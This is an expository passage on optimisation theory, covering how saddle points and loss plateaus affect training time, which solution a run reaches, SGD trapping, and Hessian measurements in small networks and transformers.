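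Changing the initialisation scale is an imperfect test because it can change the solution as well as the time spent on the plateau. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can run a control by copying the weights in the middle of a plateau, pushing the copy along the descending direction that the original later takes, and training both. If the copy reaches the same solution as the original, only earlier, the time spent on the plateau did no harm.

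| Claim | What to compare | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same training loss | Loss on the full training set, at equal times since escape and at the end | Slow runs level off higher than fast ones |
| Same generalisation error | Error on held-out examples, at the end and at its lowest point | Held-out error differs although training loss agrees |
| Same solution | Outputs on held-out inputs, then weights after matching up the hidden units | Runs from different scales disagree more than runs from one scale |

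In one-pass training, one measurement is enough to test the first two claims. On a fixed dataset with noisy labels, training error and held-out error diverge. In Maleknia and Sato's experiment, a network with two tanh units came close to the true function and then fit the noise. If two such runs are stopped after the same training time, the one that escaped the saddle later may have the lower held-out error, so the comparison should also include the lowest held-out error each run reached.

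### What a fixed budget does

A run can pass all these tests and still give a worse network when training has a deadline. The two-weight example gives these values:

| Training stops at | Loss from ε = 0.1 | Loss from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| t = 5 | 0.00001 | 0.48 |
| t = 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.005 |
| t = 12 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At t = 5 one network has learned the task and the other has learned almost nothing. The slower network reaches a loss of 0.00001 only at t = 9.6, and by t = 12 both losses are negligible.

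From any small, equal starting values, the run takes 2.7 time units after the half-way point to reach that loss. The total time is therefore the escape time plus 2.7, and a shorter run gives a worse result even if the saddle does no harm in the long run.

With three weights, a small start delays learning even more. At t = 200, a run from ε = 0.01 has long since finished, while one from ε = 0.001 still has a loss of 0.5 and needs another 800 time units to reach half the target. Comparing two optimisers at a fixed number of steps has the same weakness, because the result may reflect which one left the plateau first. Shifting the curves in time shows whether it does.

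### Solutions with equal loss

Starting weights can also determine which of several perfect fits a run reaches. For example, a network might have output b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ = u₁v₁ and b₂ = u₂v₂, and be trained on a single data point with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and label 2. Every pair of coefficients with 2b₁ + b₂ = 2 fits perfectly.

If all four weights start at ε, gradient flow keeps b₂ = ε²E and b₁ = ε²E², where E changes during training until the example fits. The coefficient of the larger input, b₁, is therefore proportional to the square of b₂. Training from ε = 0.001 goes through a plateau and ends at about (b₁, b₂) = (1, 0.001), while training from ε = 1 has no plateau and ends at (0.61, 0.78).

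| True rule | Error on new inputs, ε = 0.001 | Error on new inputs, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.000001 | 0.76 |
| 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 0.80 | 0.0005 |

Both networks have zero training loss. The errors are mean squared errors for independent inputs with variance one. Starting from small weights lowers the error if the true rule uses few inputs and raises it otherwise.

This preference for few inputs is well established for networks of this type. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) credit Woodworth and colleagues with showing that very small starting weights act like a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. For matrix factorisation, Bocchi and colleagues cite results in which gradient methods favour the solution with the smallest sum of singular values, which tends to have low rank.

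For their network with squared activations, Bocchi and colleagues found that the student converges to the zero-error solution nearest to its starting weights. With two student units and one teacher unit, overlaps with the teacher that start at 0.006 and 0.008 end at 0.85 and 1.13, while overlaps that start at 0.008 and −0.006 end at 1.13 and −0.85. All the overlaps grow at the same rate during the plateau, which preserves their ratios, so the starting weights still affect which solution the student reaches.

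In general, let ρ₀ be the matrix of starting overlaps between student and teacher. The final overlaps are

√(p/p*) · ρ₀ (ρ₀ᵀρ₀)^(−1/2)

Bocchi and colleagues show that the matrix ρ(ρᵀρ)^(−1/2) stays constant throughout training. Their derivation assumes a small learning rate and student vectors that start perpendicular to each other and equal in length. They checked the prediction numerically for six student and three teacher units.

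Since all these end points have zero error, they count as the same solution under every definition except the strictest, which requires the weights to be equal. For this network, the right comparison is between the matrices A from the plateau calculation, which agree.

The rule that training ends at the solution nearest its starting point does not hold for every model. A two-weight run that starts at u = 0.1, v = 0 ends at (1.002, 0.998), slightly away from the nearest point with uv = 1, which is (1.026, 0.975).

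Noise can move a run along a set of equal-loss solutions, but it doesn't always. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies losses with one or two weights, including a case where a line of minima leads to an even flatter point. It reports that if the loss curves upwards across the line, the noise knocks the weights off it and they gradually drift to the flattest point. If the loss has no curvature in any direction on the line, the gradient noise also vanishes there, and the weights stay wherever they arrive. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, also find that flat directions strongly affect where SGD settles late in training. Both results mean that runs with different seeds can end at different points with the same loss.

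### Gradient noise that holds a network at a saddle

Lee and colleagues' theorem on avoiding strict saddles covers gradient descent without noise. Training with small batches can change the outcome where the noise vanishes at the saddle. A tanh or GELU unit with zero weights and bias stays at zero whichever examples SGD draws, and two identical units stay identical, as they do under gradient flow. A hidden layer of 100 units has 100 regions where one unit is zero and 4,950 where two units are identical, one for each pair.

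A training step close to such a region multiplies the displacement from it by a random factor. Ziyin, Li and colleagues proved in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that, in one dimension, the saddle attracts SGD if and only if the average logarithm of that factor is negative. The saddle can attract SGD even when the average loss curves downwards.

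The two-weight network illustrates this when we train it on two examples with input 1 and labels 1 and −0.5, drawing one at random for each step. The best fit is uv = 0.25, and the curvature at the origin is −0.25 along u = v, so the origin is a strict saddle. Near the origin, a step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement along u = v by 1 + η if the label is 1 and by 1 − η/2 if it is −0.5.

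- At η = 0.1, one step of each sort multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. The weights escape.
- At η = 1.2, the product is 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. A typical run shrinks towards the origin, although the average factor per step is 1.3. A few lucky runs with many examples labelled 1 produce that average.

The origin attracts SGD for learning rates between 1 and about 1.56. For small learning rates, Ziyin and colleagues approximate the lower limit as twice the absolute value of the average curvature, divided by the average of the squared per-example curvatures, which gives 0.8 here.

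This seems to contradict older proofs that stochastic methods avoid strict saddles, a line of work that goes back to Pemantle and to Brandière and Duflo and is reviewed in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020). Ziyin and colleagues explain that the literature on escape by SGD often assumes noise that does not vanish at the saddle, but here the noise does vanish. They also find that SGD does escape if the learning rate is small enough, so whether it gets trapped depends on both the saddle and the learning rate.

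To look for the effect in image networks, Chen, Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using GELU instead of ReLU. After training, many layers had large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and output weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units.

In their next experiment, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.1. Runs that stayed on this plateau longer before the learning rate dropped to 0.01 ended with higher test accuracy and fewer distinct units, averaged over eight repetitions.

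A linear model suggests why. A direction of strength s collapses if s is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ measures the gradient noise. The logarithm of its learned strength then typically changes at the rate 2s − ηζ². With s = 0.1 and ηζ² = 0.4, the logarithm falls by 0.2 per time unit, so after 50 units the learned strength is e^10, or about 22,000, times smaller. If the learning rate then drops tenfold, the logarithm rises by 0.16 per time unit, and recovery takes 62.5 units. Each unit now takes ten times as many steps, so recovery takes 12.5 times as many steps as the collapse did. When training labels are noisy, the weak directions are mostly noise, so it helps to learn them late or not at all.

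This evidence has gaps. Chen and colleagues did not measure the Hessian on the plateau, and the plateau may be a noise floor rather than a saddle, since it falls once the learning rate drops. In their theory, the attraction depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, but changing the batch size affected the number of distinct units in complicated ways. Groups of identical units also form without noise when several student units learn the same teacher unit. In the linear model, lowering the learning rate can reverse the collapse, so part of the loss of directions is again a delay, which becomes permanent under a fixed training budget.

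Sahasrabudhe's transformer escaped later at higher learning rates and never converged at a rate of 0.005. The failure to converge is consistent with a trap of this kind, but instability would explain it equally well.

### Do trained networks end at saddles?

Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, argued that deep networks converge to "good" saddle points with many flat directions, and that this is harmless. They trained a network with 25 hidden ReLU units on MNIST and computed all 19,885 eigenvalues of its Hessian at the end of training. The network trained with momentum reached 96.35% accuracy, with 15,877 positive eigenvalues, 2,383 negative and about 1,620 zero. A similar network trained on features from CIFAR-10 images also ended with hundreds of negative eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues also remained after training with added noise, which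 should help escape saddles.

Sankar and Balasubramanian's stopping rule weakens that conclusion. They stopped their runs when the error changed by less than about 0.001 between passes through the data, which can also happen on a plateau. In the two-weight example with ε = 0.001, the loss falls by only 0.000006 in the first time unit, so a similar rule would end the run at a loss of 0.5, and training would appear to have converged to a saddle. They did not continue the runs to see whether the loss fell further.

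They also counted the negative eigenvalues without reporting their sizes. At a learning rate of 0.01, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 needs a million steps to magnify a displacement by a factor of e. The loss of a network with such eigenvalues may still be falling, but too slowly to notice.

The zero eigenvalues probably come from border pixels that are blank in every image. Several optimisers and starting schemes gave almost exactly 1,625 zero eigenvalues, which is 25 × 65. If 65 border pixels are always blank, the 25 weights attached to each of them never affect the loss. In any case, flat directions do not make a point a saddle, since the global minima in Bocchi and colleagues' model have many of them.

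Newer measurements fit the milder claim that trained networks often keep some weak downward curvature. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computed the full Hessian of a trained MNIST network with 386 weights. Most eigenvalues were close to zero or slightly negative, while the largest was about 6. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) found that one of the points where a flatness-seeking optimiser ended was a clear saddle. Sahasrabudhe's transformer, by contrast, had a positive lowest eigenvalue once it had converged. Whether a run ends at a saddle seems to depend on the optimiser and on how long training continues.

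### Plateaus in transformers

In small transformers, there is fairly good evidence that the loss plateau delays learning without changing the final performance. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. Each step used 256 new examples, so training and test loss were the same. The network soon got the first output right, which only required copying, and then its loss stalled before dropping suddenly to the optimum.

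The attention weights improved gradually between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. Gopalani and Hu then interfered with them:

- Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network converge sooner.
- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the network converge much later.
- Fixing the attention weights at their final values removed any significant plateau, whereas fixing the feed-forward layer or the embeddings did not.

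The runs therefore differed mainly in when they reached the solution. Gopalani and Hu did not compute a Hessian, so a saddle is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of this plateau.

Sahasrabudhe measured the negative curvature, and the loss after the plateau fell to near zero for every number of candidate answers K from 3 to 36. The length of the plateau depended on the size of the dataset, not on K. It was about 1,600 steps for 10,000 examples and 3,950 for 20,000, and over a wider range it grew as the 1.19th power of the dataset size. Linear networks trained on the same task never left the plateau, even though its loss was the same, so the loss at a plateau is not enough to tell whether the plateau will end.

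The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that in controlled settings many heads acquire this behaviour gradually and their contributions are mostly additive, although the total effect looks abrupt. It also reports that the link between head specialisation and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

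Theories that link saddle points to learning in steps use simplified models. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), softmax attention heads first compete for the most important pattern and then specialise one after another. *Position* (2025) explains plateaus and sudden new abilities with layerwise linear models, which learn frequent skills first. Gopalani and Hu object that saddle-to-saddle explanations of transformers need assumptions such as diagonal attention matrices and starting weights close to zero.

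Gopalani and Hu also checked larger models for one symptom of the plateau they saw in small ones, nearly parallel hidden states for different words. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average cosine similarity between hidden states rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Sharing this symptom with the small models does not establish that the larger ones were near a saddle.

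Curvature measurements in large models are hard to interpret as well. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. It found negative eigenvalues in healthy runs at every model size.

The study also identifies a bias in the usual method, which computes the lowest eigenvalue on one batch. Suppose one batch gives curvatures of 1 and −1 along two directions and another gives −1 and 1. Each has a lowest eigenvalue of −1, but the average loss has zero curvature in both directions. Single batches therefore exaggerate negative curvature, so the study uses a method that averages over many batches.

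In contrast, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) found that, after rescaling each direction as the optimiser does, the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024. The cause of this disagreement is still unknown. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. The measurement used a small public text collection, not the model's training data, which is unknown, so the model may not have been near a stationary point of the loss on that text. The paper calls its plot "only indicative".

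None of these studies compared the final losses of large language models trained with and without a plateau. For transformers, the evidence that a plateau leaves the final loss unchanged therefore comes from models with at most a few hundred thousand weights. Large models also rarely train to convergence, so the fixed-budget comparison is the relevant one.
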